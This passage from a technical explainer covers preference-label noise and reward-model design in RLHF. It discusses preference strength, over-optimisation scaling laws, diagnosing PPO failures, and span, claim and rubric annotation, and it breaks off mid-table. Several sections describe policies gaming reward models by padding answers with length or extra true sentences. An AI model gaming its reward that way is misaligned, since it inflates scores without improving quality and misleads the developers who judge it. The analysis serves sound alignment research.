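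The policy can easily exploit a biased score by writing longer answers. In the earlier example where length decided 30% of judgements, the reward model gave the longer answer a bonus of 0.79. Suppose the starting model would end an answer at a certain point half the time. A policy that always continues there adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the KL divergence, which is a penalty of only 0.035 points when β is 0.05. The reward model may give very little for getting the dose right if most annotators missed such errors.

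Correcting for length may not be enough to prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. A length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Perhaps the policies came to rely on other features instead.

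### Grading labels with ten reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, followed suspect labels from the dataset to PPO. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, changing the order of the data each time. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the difference over the ten models. They called this average the preference strength.

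The preference strength was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had trained on those labels. Some of these labels are plainly wrong. In one pair, the user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and one reply was "That's a tough one" while the other was a paragraph of sensible advice. The label favoured the first reply, and the preference strength was −5.86. The strength was 0.0027 for a pair of nearly identical questions about a running routine, and 9.16 for a pair in which a refusal to reveal a singer's home address was preferred to an answer that gave one.

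Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% in a group with strength near zero, and 16.4% in the 500 pairs with the lowest strength.

The researchers then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The rest learned useful preferences, although the model trained on the highest tenth was not the best, apparently because its pairs were so easy that it learned superficial patterns. When they reversed the labels in the two lowest tenths, those pairs became useful training data too.

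A negative strength, like a Cleanlab flag, doesn't prove that a label is wrong. It can also reflect a minority's settled taste, and reversing those labels would still raise accuracy on a validation set that mostly reflects the majority. The GPT-4 labels are better evidence, but GPT-4 may share the majority's taste, so a developer should have people check a sample before reversing any labels.

Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training with four alternatives:

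- **Flip** reverses the labels with the lowest preference strength.
- **Margin** requires a larger score difference on pairs with greater strength. As printed, the loss subtracts the required margin outside the logarithm, where it couldn't affect training, so they presumably subtracted it from the score difference instead.
- **Flip + Margin** does both.
- **Soft Label + Margin** softens the labels on pairs with negative strength and adds the margin to all pairs.

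### PPO without a KL penalty

To expose differences between the reward models, Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty and ran PPO for 2,000 iterations with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy. Its answers could be up to 512 tokens long.

KL divergence climbed rapidly late in training and fluctuated widely with the ordinary and Margin reward models, which kept the suspect labels. It rose steadily with the three that flipped or softened those labels. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's tokens are on average, also fluctuated late in training with the first two models but stayed fairly steady with the other three.

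Since the optimiser's settings were the same throughout, the suspect labels are a likely cause of the difference. But the curves appear to show one run per reward model, so some of the difference could be chance. A steady rise in KL divergence shows that the policy changed at a steady rate, not that its answers improved.

A follow-up paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), gives a better idea of the effect on quality. GPT-4 compared answers from each new policy with those from ordinary RLHF, using 100 prompts per test. The table gives wins, ties and losses for the new policy. The soft-label version in this paper sets every label's target from its preference strength, so labels with strongly negative strength are effectively reversed.

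| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 | 65 / 10 / 25 |
| Flip | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 53 / 5 / 42 |
| Flip + Margin | 59 / 35 / 6 | 28 / 56 / 16 | 67 / 8 / 25 |
| Soft labels with margin | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 | 64 / 8 / 28 |

Handling suspect labels greatly improved harmlessness but did little for helpfulness, where Flip won as often as it lost. The researchers suggest that noise was concentrated in the harmful prompts. On summaries, where they expected fewer bad labels, Margin did better than Flip. Long informative answers are more like those in the helpfulness test, so the harmlessness gains may not carry over to them.

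All four policies also beat ordinary RLHF on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended questions, with scores of 52.0 to 55.3 against 50. However, their answers averaged 356 to 386 tokens, compared with 338 for ordinary RLHF. The highest-scoring policy also produced the longest answers, so some of the gain may come from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

Besides bad labels, changes in the policy can make a reward model fail during PPO, because the policy's answers become less like the ones annotators compared. In *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, Wang and colleagues found that reward models then distinguish less clearly between answers to the same prompt. Without collecting new labels, they adjusted the reward model to spread out its scores on the policy's new answers, and repeated PPO for several rounds. With GPT-4 as judge, the policy's win rate over the starting model on helpfulness rose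 from 39% to 73% in three rounds, then fell to 67% in the fourth, even though the reward was still rising. With 100 prompts per test, the fall could be chance, but a similar fall followed the best round on both harmlessness and summaries.

### A noisy reward model beside a cleaner one

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model without added noise and another with 30% of the labels deliberately reversed, then ran PPO against each. A separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project provided a "gold" score in place of human judges.

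The gold score kept improving with the cleaner reward model but declined late in training with the noisy one, where the policy also moved further from its starting point. The final win rates were 74.3% with the cleaner model and 48.7% with the noisy one. These don't add up to 100%, so each policy was probably compared with the starting model rather than with the other policy. If so, and unless ties were common, PPO against the noisy reward model did not improve the policy.

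The higher KL divergence is surprising because random flips shrink margins, and a smaller reward under the same KL penalty should have left the policy closer to its starting point. One possible explanation is that PPO implementations often rescale rewards to a standard size, which undoes the shrinkage but enlarges the errors. Another is that the reward model trained on noisy labels had memorised wrong ones, which created isolated high scores for the policy to find.

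Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Collaborative Reward Modeling, trains two reward models together. Both train first on pairs with clear margins and then on harder ones. Within each batch, each model trains on the 70% to 80% of pairs whose labels are most probable under the other model. This is meant to stop a model from reinforcing its own mistakes.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models trained on HH-RLHF.

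| Labels reversed | Standard | One model filters its own data | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 20% | 65.8% | 70.4% | 76.2% |
| 40% | 64.4% | 67.6% | 74.4% |

The collaborative model's advantage was largest without added noise, at 11.1 points, and fell to 9.9 points with 40% of labels flipped. The advantage may therefore come as much from dropping hard or ambiguous pairs as from resisting flipped labels. At 40% noise, the collaborative model was only 1.1 points better than the standard one on held-out HH-RLHF pairs.

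Another of their experiments suggests that surprising labels are not always wrong. They trained a reward model on only the half of HH-RLHF with the highest average loss, then trained a policy against it. On harmlessness, this policy won 34% of comparisons and lost 20%. If most labels in that half had been reversed, it should have lost more often than it won. On helpfulness, it did lose more often, losing 30% of comparisons and winning 20.3%.

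### Does ten points of noise cost thirty points of win rate?

Ten more points of noise in preference data can lower win rate by 30 points, but only when the data are already extremely noisy. The claim comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, and is often repeated without that condition.

The researchers used a large reward model as the true standard and generated comparison labels from it with error rates from 5% to 50%. They trained 770-million-parameter language models on summaries and helpful dialogue, then measured the win rate, which is how often the reward model scored their answers above the starting model's. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training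 still improved the answers slightly at a 45% error rate, but made them worse at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

The flip rate at which this cliff occurs probably depends on the number of labels. The summary experiment had up to about 370,000 pairs. By the earlier formula for effective dataset size, these are equivalent to about 15,000 error-free pairs at a flip rate of 40%. A project with 40,000 pairs would have the same effective number at a flip rate of 19%. The formula is only a rough guide, but a project with few expert labels shouldn't assume that a flip rate below 30% is safe.

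The experiments also used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues expect similar results with PPO but didn't test it. They found that the type of noise made little difference, but none of their three types pushed labels in a shared direction, as a bias towards length does. One reversed labels at random, another made errors more likely on close pairs, and the third added an independent error to each text's score.

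Strengthening the KL penalty did not offset the noise and sometimes made results worse. Removing pairs close in quality helped when errors were more likely on those pairs, but not when errors were random. However, the researchers measured differences in quality with the true standard, which a developer doesn't have.

### Why accuracy can hold up when the policy doesn't

*Two Minds Better Than One* found that, with the same data, label errors lowered the policy's win rate much more than the reward model's accuracy. For the standard reward model, reversing 40% of labels lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on RewardBench and 8.1 points on held-out HH-RLHF pairs, but reversing 30% lowered the policy's win rate by 25.6 points.

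Low starting accuracy explains part of this. Without added noise, the standard reward model was right on only two thirds of RewardBench pairs, which is already close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Zhang and colleagues used Skywork-Reward, a more carefully selected dataset, RewardBench accuracy fell from 83.9% to 69.4% with 20% of labels reversed and to 60.6% with 40%.

The test pairs are also a poor guide to the texts that matter most in PPO, because they come from other models and the policy gradually produces answers unlike any in the test. Accuracy also doesn't measure how large an error is. In the example with rare large errors, the reward model was right on 99% of pairs, but choosing the best of 256 answers gave worse results than choosing the best of four. If label errors create even a few such mistakes, PPO may steer the policy toward them even if they don't show up in a test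 of several thousand ordinary pairs.

A more relevant test before PPO is to sample 64 answers to each of a few hundred prompts and have people compare the answer the reward model scores highest with a random one. If people prefer the top answer much less often than the reward model predicts, the model isn't ready for strong optimisation.

### How far the policy can safely move

Over-optimisation doesn't require label errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller ones on its labels. The labels always favoured the answer with the higher gold score, but policies trained on the smaller models still improved at first and then declined. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

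$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta_R \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where α and β_R depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. (This β_R is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The gold score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β_R − 1). If α is 1 and β_R is 0.4, for example, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 20.

Larger policies started out better and gained less, but over-optimised by about the same amount. At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the policy's reward-model score but didn't measurably improve its gold score. In this experiment, the penalty did no more for true quality than stopping earlier would have. The same formula later fitted results from methods without a separate reward model.

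Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, connect the useful amount of movement to the number of labels. They treat the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, they prove that the average gain in quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

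where *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit. Ten times as many labels raise the useful KL divergence by only about 2.3. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

Random label noise doesn't change the upper limit, although it can leave a policy further below that limit. But the theory doesn't account for errors that annotators share, and *p* is hard to estimate for real prompts. The theory is more useful as a reason to reduce the KL budget when labels are scarce than as a formula for setting it.

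### Is the problem in the labels or the optimiser?

A bad PPO run can also result from a learning rate that is too high, batches that are too small or a value model that predicts poorly. Better labels won't fix these problems. If the score rises while the text gets worse, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model, but the optimiser is the more likely cause if the score and the text quality both collapse.

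Best-of-*n* sampling gives stronger evidence, because it uses the reward model without PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found a similar relationship between reward-model score and gold score for both methods, although reinforcement learning needed a higher KL divergence to reach the same scores. A developer should therefore compare PPO answers with best-of-*n* answers that have the same average reward-model score. If people dislike both, the reward model is at fault, but if they dislike only the PPO answers, the developer should examine the optimiser. This test only covers moderate optimisation, since best-of-*n* needs impractically many answers to reach the scores of a long PPO run.

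The developer can also replace the reward model with a rule that can't be wrong, such as giving a point to every answer between 300 and 400 words. If PPO is still unstable, the labels aren't the cause.

For a fuller answer, the developer can train three reward models on resampled labels and run PPO against each with three random seeds. Large differences between seeds for the same reward model suggest that the optimiser is the cause, while large differences between reward models suggest a problem with the labels or with how the reward models were trained. Nine runs take a lot of compute, but the developer can use a smaller policy if it shows the same symptoms. People still need to read the results, because these comparisons won't reveal a bias that all three reward models learned from the annotators.

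### Warning signs during training

| Warning sign | Likely source | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises but readers stop preferring the new answers | Reward model | At regular intervals, have people compare new answers with the starting model's, without knowing which is which |
| KL divergence suddenly accelerates or swings | Either | Repeat the run with the same reward model and a lower learning rate. A jump that returns at the same score suggests the reward model |
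| Perplexity jumps | Either | Read the answers with the highest perplexity and look for repetition or broken text |
| Answers keep getting longer | Reward model | Score padded and trimmed versions of the same answers, and compare win rates at similar lengths |
| Reward models trained with different seeds disagree more about new answers than about the starting model's | Reward model | Score both sets of answers with all the models and count reversed rankings |
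| Scores for different answers to one prompt move closer together | Reward model or loss of variety | Read several answers per prompt. If they still differ in quality, collect new labels on them |
| Answers to unrelated prompts share openings or headings | Either | Count repeated openings, then test whether removing them lowers the score |
| The value model's predictions get worse | Optimiser | Compare predicted and final scores a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the text |
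| The score drops suddenly and doesn't recover | Optimiser | Restart from an earlier checkpoint with smaller updates and another seed |

The first check is the most important because it is the only one that directly measures whether the text is getting better. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about plus or minus five percentage points, so the check can detect a large decline but not a small one. The readers need more time and better references than the original annotators had. If hurried annotators' labels led the reward model to favour long answers, equally hurried readers would keep preferring the policy's answers as they grew longer.

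## Choosing what annotators judge

Overall preferences may not reflect an error that most annotators miss, such as the wrong dose in the diabetes example. Even if every annotator notices the error, the label "A" doesn't show which paragraph of B contained it. Developers can reduce both problems by asking annotators to judge parts of a text instead of the whole.

| Unit | Annotator's task | How it becomes a reward |
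|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Choose the better of two answers | One score at the end of the answer |
| Aspect | Say which answer is more accurate, more complete or clearer | One score per aspect, added up with weights |
| Marked span | Highlight passages that are wrong, irrelevant or well put | A penalty at the passage, or a training pair made of the original and a corrected version |
| Single claim | Decide whether each clause or sentence is true | The share of true claims, or a reward after each one |
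| Rubric item | Check the answer against each item on a list | A weighted average of the item scores |

Comparing whole texts has the advantage of not requiring a theory of what makes an answer good. But annotators who can't assess the substance may judge something else. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists long factual answers, advanced code and mathematics as hard to compare, and warns that someone who doesn't understand a piece of code may judge it by its style.

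### Marking errors instead of choosing a winner

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compares overall preferences with detailed error marks from the same annotators. Its models are very old, but few other experiments make this comparison so directly.

Their policy answered ambiguous factual questions using Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. Human-written answers to these questions averaged about 65 words, which is short for long-form text. The researchers selected 15 crowd workers after reviewing about 70 qualification tests.

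For the detailed feedback, a worker read one answer and highlighted anything irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any fact that was wrong or unsupported by the passages. The worker then listed information from the passages that the answer should have included, and rewrote the answer to fix every problem. For the preference feedback, a worker compared four answers to the same question, which gives six pairs, and could mark ties.

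Each task took about 6 minutes per question and cost $1.65, so the same money bought either a full account of the errors in one answer or six preferences among four answers. Workers could also refer to a human-written answer, which a developer labelling new prompts usually won't have.

Two workers marked the same 300 answers. They rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant, 92% on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% on whether the answer was complete. Wu and colleagues say that agreement on overall preferences was lower but don't give the figure.

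These rates don't correct for chance. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete, and two people randomly giving that label at the same rate would agree 62.5% of the time, so kappa for completeness is about 0.60. In the training data, 48% of sub-sentences had a relevance error, which puts kappa for relevance at about 0.66. The same calculation gives 0.82 for factual errors, but the training data leave out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance. If including them halved the error rate to 16%, kappa would be 0.70. All three estimates are still well above the 0.45 or so from early projects that used overall preferences, though these workers checked short answers with the evidence in front of them.

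Correcting for chance agreement matters most when errors are rare. Two annotators who each flag 3% of sentences, with no overlap, will still agree on 94%. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), annotators applying a two-way label in one language agreed 89% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.25. Those figures imply that about 92% of the labels fell in one category. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and patterns of disagreement alongside any single measure. For error marks, the most useful addition is how often a second annotator also flags a sentence that the first one flagged.

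### Turning error marks into rewards

Wu and colleagues trained three reward models on the detailed feedback. One predicts whether each sub-sentence is relevant, another whether each sentence is factually correct, and the last gives the whole answer a score for completeness. The total reward is

$$R = 0.3\sum_i c_i + 0.5\sum_j f_j + 0.3\,m - \text{KL penalty}$$

where *c_i* is +1 if sub-sentence *i* seems relevant and −1 if not, *f_j* does the same for the facts in sentence *j*, and *m* is the completeness score. PPO receives each reward at the end of the passage that earned it, so even the opening paragraphs get a direct training signal.

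A side experiment on toxic language shows how much the timing of scores can matter. The researchers used the same automatic toxicity detector to score either the whole text or the change in toxicity after each sentence. The average toxicity of the worst of four samples was 0.130 with one score per text and 0.081 with one per sentence. Better labels can't explain the improvement, because both versions used the same detector. However, the texts were at most 48 tokens long, and the researchers tuned the two versions separately.

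Summing scores by sentence also rewards the policy for writing more. With these weights, an extra one-clause sentence that is true but irrelevant gains 0.5 for its facts and loses only 0.3 for relevance. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, answers became 76% longer and the policy copied large parts of the passages.

The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of held-out pairs, while a reward model trained on overall preferences did so in 57.2%. The researchers take this as support for their view that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective. But the gap of 13.7 points doesn't measure the benefit of asking a narrower question, because the two sets of pairs were labeled differently. For overall preferences, people chose between answers, and ties (about 12% of pairs) were removed. For completeness, a program rather than people ranked the answers. It used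 the worker's corrected answer to work out which passage sentences a complete answer should draw on, then ranked other answers by how well they matched that list. A model can learn a program's consistent rule more easily than people's choices. To measure the benefit of a narrower question, the same people would have to compare the same pairs twice, once for completeness and once overall.

Workers compared answers from the trained policies on 200 test questions. They preferred the policy trained on detailed feedback 30.5% of the time and the one trained on overall preferences 24.5% of the time, and called a tie on the other 45%. That difference, 61 wins to 49, could easily be chance. The difference was clearer on completeness alone, where the detailed-feedback policy won 19.5% of the time and lost 9.5%. Detailed feedback seems to have improved completeness, which it measured, with little effect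 on overall preference.

### Checking one clause at a time

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether annotators agree more when they judge a long summary in small pieces. The annotators judged faithfulness, meaning whether the source document supports the summary's claims. Three annotators gave each of 120 summaries an overall rating. Three also judged every clause of the same summaries as supported or unsupported, and the share of supported clauses became the score.

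Annotators' scores varied less when they judged clauses than when they rated whole summaries. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for summaries of science fiction stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical papers. For biomedical summaries, the drop was smaller, from 11.7 to 9.3, when the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases from the papers. The biomedical results are more reliable because the overall ratings of the science fiction summaries came from an earlier project with different annotators.

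Some of this improvement is just arithmetic. A summary of 227 words contains about 22 clauses at ten words each. If each annotator independently misjudges 10% of them, the standard deviation of their scores will be

$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{22}} \approx 6.4$$

which is close to what Krishna and colleagues observed. Annotators can therefore give a summary nearly the same score while objecting to different clauses. That is good enough for ranking summaries, but it could penalise the wrong sentences if the developer uses the marks as rewards.

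A test with planted errors gives better evidence about individual clauses. The researchers changed a name or added a negation in 50 clauses and left another 50 unchanged. Annotators classified 93% of the clauses correctly, with a kappa of 0.71. Since half the clauses were wrong, that kappa corresponds to a raw agreement of about 85.5%, which the earlier formula converts to an accuracy of 92%. The formula works well here because every clause has one right answer.

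Annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause, or about 15 minutes for a typical summary. The first five clauses took almost two minutes each, because annotators were still becoming familiar with the source document. Software that highlighted the relevant parts of the source sped up these first clauses but didn't improve accuracy or save time overall. Most annotators said they needed to read the whole document anyway.

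Krishna and colleagues also tried having each annotator judge a random half of the clauses. The resulting ranking of summaries correlated with the ranking from all the clauses (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), but the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. When annotators judged 30% or fewer of the clauses in the biomedical summaries, their judgements varied more than overall ratings of those summaries did. Halving the clauses saves less than half the time, because annotators still have to read the source.

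Sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. If a text contains one wrong dose, an annotator who judges a random half of the claims will miss it half the time. Three annotators with independently drawn halves will all miss it one time in eight, however carefully they read. Krishna and colleagues considered this a minor problem because summaries then contained plenty of errors, but it becomes more serious as policies improve and errors become rarer. For medical answers, it would be safer to check every claim about doses and sample the rest.

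Treating all claims as equally important can also rank an answer with a serious error above one with minor errors. An answer that makes 22 claims scores 95% if it gets one dose wrong, but 91% if it has two harmless slips. The share of true claims also favours short, cautious answers, so a developer who uses it as a reward needs to measure completeness too. Krishna and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to coherence, which depends on the whole text and is probably harder to judge in pieces.

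### Turning highlighted passages into better answers

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) used highlights to produce training pairs. Annotators read two answers to a difficult question about a document, highlighted what they liked and disliked in each, and ticked reasons from a list. They then chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked passages per answer.

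The Llama model that had written the answers then revised them, fixing one disliked passage at a time from start to finish. Each revision gave a training pair, with the newer version as the winner. This produced 1,303 pairs from 277 answers.

Adding highlights and reasons to a comparison of two answers increased the time it took from 419 to 455 seconds, or 9%. By the researchers' count, a comparison with highlights and reasons yields 10.4 pairs instead of one, which makes each pair more than nine times as fast to collect. However, they caution against simply counting pairs, and revisions of the same answer are far from independent.

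Four annotators labelled the same 100 items. Their kappa on which answer was better was 0.47, but their agreement on the exact highlights and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the differences in highlights and reasons aren't real disagreement, because annotators didn't have to mark every fault and might endorse each other's highlights if asked. This is plausible and easy to check by showing annotators each other's highlights mixed with random passages. Until then, an unmarked passage shouldn't count as good.

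The researchers trained Llama directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. They compared the results using Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses so that a larger gap means a higher expected win rate. In 263 human comparisons on 40 prompts, training on overall preferences produced a rating of 1465, and training on the revisions produced 1634. The 169-point gap means the model trained on revisions would be expected to win about 73% of the time. However, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, which barely excludes zero.

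The content of the pairs mattered more than their number. With only as many revision pairs as the other methods had, the rating was still 1620, and with just the original and the fully revised answer it was 1612. Most of the benefit therefore came from having an improved answer to learn from.

The labels on these pairs are correct only if each revision is an improvement. Nobody confirmed this for every step, and CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a half-revised answer may be worse than the original because its style or aims have become inconsistent. They also found that DPO could fail badly on such similar pairs. Before training a reward model on these pairs, a developer should check whether revisions tend to be longer and have people compare a sample of them with the originals.

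### Learning a rubric from comparisons

Rubrics divide quality into items that matter for a particular question, but experts need a lot of time to write one for every prompt. Lv and colleagues trained a language model to write them instead. Their 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, judged only which report was better in each of the 5,651 pairs described earlier, not individual rubric items. Their errors therefore entered the data as they would with an ordinary reward model.

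For each question, the model writes a list of items with weights. Another language model scores both reports on every item from 1 to 10, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A report's total is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where *w_k* is the weight of item *k* and *v_k* is the report's score on it. During training, the rubric writer gains a point if the report that most experts preferred has the higher total and loses a point if it doesn't. It also earns a reward when a language model considers the rubric coherent and thorough.

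The annotators' agreement rate of 71.4% corresponds to a kappa of 0.428. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts. The researchers deliberately made the pairs hard to judge by keeping only the two best reports for each question.

On held-out pairs, total scores from the trained writer's rubrics matched the experts' choice 65.68% of the time, compared with 60.80% for rubrics from GPT-5 and 59.93% when GPT-5 chose a report directly. A general human-written rubric for all questions matched 48.78% of the time, no better than guessing. With about 565 test pairs, each figure could be off by four points, so the improvement over GPT-5 is likely but not certain. Dropping the reward for coherence and thoroughness gave 64.81%, not measurably different from 65.68%.

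Lv and colleagues then used the rubrics as rewards to train a research system. The system scored 49.3 on a public benchmark for research reports, compared with 43.4 with rubrics from GPT-5 and 42.9 with the general rubric. Language models score the reports on that benchmark, and a language model also scored the system's reports during training, so some of the gain may come from learning to write reports that language models score highly.

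This approach reuses the same human labels for new questions. It takes little expert time but a lot of computing, since the researchers needed 192 graphics processors just to run the judge.

### Does human agreement cap a model's accuracy?

If the experts' 71.4% agreement were an upper limit on accuracy, as Lv and colleagues claim, their rubric writer would have achieved 73% of the possible improvement over guessing.

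A model can agree with readers more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each reader independently picks report A over report B 70% of the time. Two readers then agree 58% of the time, while a model that always picks A agrees with each reader 70% of the time. Whatever the split, a model that picks the more popular report agrees with readers at least as often as they agree with each other, and the two rates are equal only if readers are unanimous or evenly split.

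The rubric writer is only 37% of the way from guessing to the 92% limit calculated earlier for independent errors. The real limit probably lies between the two.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found in simulations that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. In one simulation, two annotators labelled items with some randomness, and a simple model trained on their labels. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16, but the model's kappa with them was 0.35. The model's agreement could also be higher when the annotators applied different thresholds, but it was lower when they relied heavily on information that the model didn't have.

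That exception is relevant to long texts. If experts know the correct dose and the reward model hasn't learned it, the model's accuracy may stay below the experts' agreement rate however many labels it is trained on. A model stuck at 66% could be missing such knowledge, and a developer who assumes 71% is the ceiling would stop looking for what is missing.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats a classifier's accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on its true accuracy. The bound fails if the model has learned a bias that the annotators share, such as a preference for longer texts.

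### Ties and strength of preference

When two long answers are about equally good, an annotator who has to pick one produces a nearly random label. A tie option avoids this but gives annotators another way to disagree, as happened with the Allen Institute's experts. Developers often discard ties, but a tie is evidence that the two answers' scores should be close.

An extension of the Bradley–Terry model, due to Davidson, makes use of ties. If Δ is the margin between A and B, the chances are

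$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu}$$

where ν measures how readily annotators call ties. With ν at 1, they call a tie on a third of pairs with equal scores, 24% of pairs with a margin of 2 and 12% of pairs with a margin of 4. Annotators who use ties differently need different values of ν.

An annotator may also call a tie because they can't tell which answer is better. Such a tie gives no information about the margin, so the interface should offer "about equal" and "can't judge" as separate choices.

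On a strength scale, annotators record how much better the winner is. The three-day repeat test described earlier suggests that they are more likely to repeat a choice they rated "much better" than one they rated "slightly better". But annotators can mean different things by "much better", and a developer who turns each level directly into a required margin builds those differences into the reward model. It is safer to compare how often each annotator uses each level, then use the strength ratings to decide which labels to check or how much weight to give them.

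*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts agree more when they rate items or when they compare them. Fifteen experts judged Chinese paintings on five aspects, once by rating each painting from 1 to 5 and once by comparing pairs, with ties allowed. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all experts rank the paintings identically, was 0.697 for rankings based on ratings and 0.795 for those based on comparisons. The experts made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but the researchers report that comparisons still produced higher agreement when they equalised the numbers.

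The result may not carry over to long texts, because a second 600-word answer doubles the reading, while a second painting takes only moments to look at. Ratings can also show that both answers are bad, which comparisons can't. Zhao and colleagues used paintings with consistent ratings to fix the scale and comparisons to order the rest. For long answers, a developer can get some of the same benefit by asking annotators which answer is better and then whether each would be acceptable on its own.

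### When finer feedback doesn't help

Judging finer units does not always increase agreement. Zhao and colleagues cite a machine translation experiment in which annotators agreed more when comparing translations side by side than when marking errors in them. Judging finer units can also take much longer. The Allen Institute's separate judgements of each quality, for example, took 90 minutes.

The most direct counter-evidence comes from image generation. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,000 images that people had rated for how well they suited a prompt and purpose. One reward model predicted the average rating directly. Others first predicted separate attributes, such as whether an image was distorted or matched the nouns in the prompt, and then combined these predictions into one score. The direct model predicted people's ratings better, even when the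 others had attribute labels for the same number of images. Its advantage was larger for a fixed budget, since each attribute label would also cost money.

AI models supplied the attribute labels, so this isn't a clean test of human feedback. It does show the danger of basing every judgement on a fixed list of attributes. If people like an image for a reason that isn't on the list, the combined score can't reflect it. Finer feedback did help when Collins and colleagues created an artificial task in which they knew all the attributes that mattered.

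A rubric for long answers can leave out qualities that matter. If it lists accuracy, completeness and tone but not repetition, the policy can repeat itself without penalty. A developer can look for omissions by also collecting an overall preference and checking how well the separate scores predict it. When the scores mispredict the preference on pairs where several annotators agreed, the annotators' explanations may suggest what is missing, though people don't always know why they chose an answer.

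Someone also has to decide how much each aspect counts. Wu and colleagues trained three versions of their policy that differed only in the weight on relevance. The table gives the share of passages that their own reward models classified as relevant and factually correct, the completeness score, and the average length.

| Weight on relevance | Relevant | Factually correct | Completeness | Length |
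|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

They chose 0.3 because it balanced the three rewards and let all of them rise during training. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it doesn't show what readers want. Annotators who agree about each aspect can still disagree about which policy is best, and a developer who fixes the weights settles that disagreement for them. Fitting the weights to overall preferences gives annotators more say, although average weights may suit few of them.

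### One long answer, labelled in three ways

Suppose the version of answer B with a wrong dose, from the diabetes example, has 30 sentences, is clearer than answer A and leaves out some side effects.

In a whole-text comparison, an annotator reads both answers in about seven minutes and picks one. The seven-to-five split described earlier gives A a slightly higher score, but it doesn't separate the annotators who missed the wrong dose from those who cared more about clarity.

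If annotators check every sentence against a medical reference, they should find 29 correct and one wrong. At 41 seconds each, this takes about 20 minutes. With Wu and colleagues' weight of 0.5, B scores 14 points for its facts, and a version with the right dose scores 15. The penalty applies to the sentence with the mistake, but the policy could recover the lost point by adding two true sentences anywhere in the answer.

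The last option is a rubric. These weights and scores are invented:

| Item | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses are correct | 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Covers the main side effects | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
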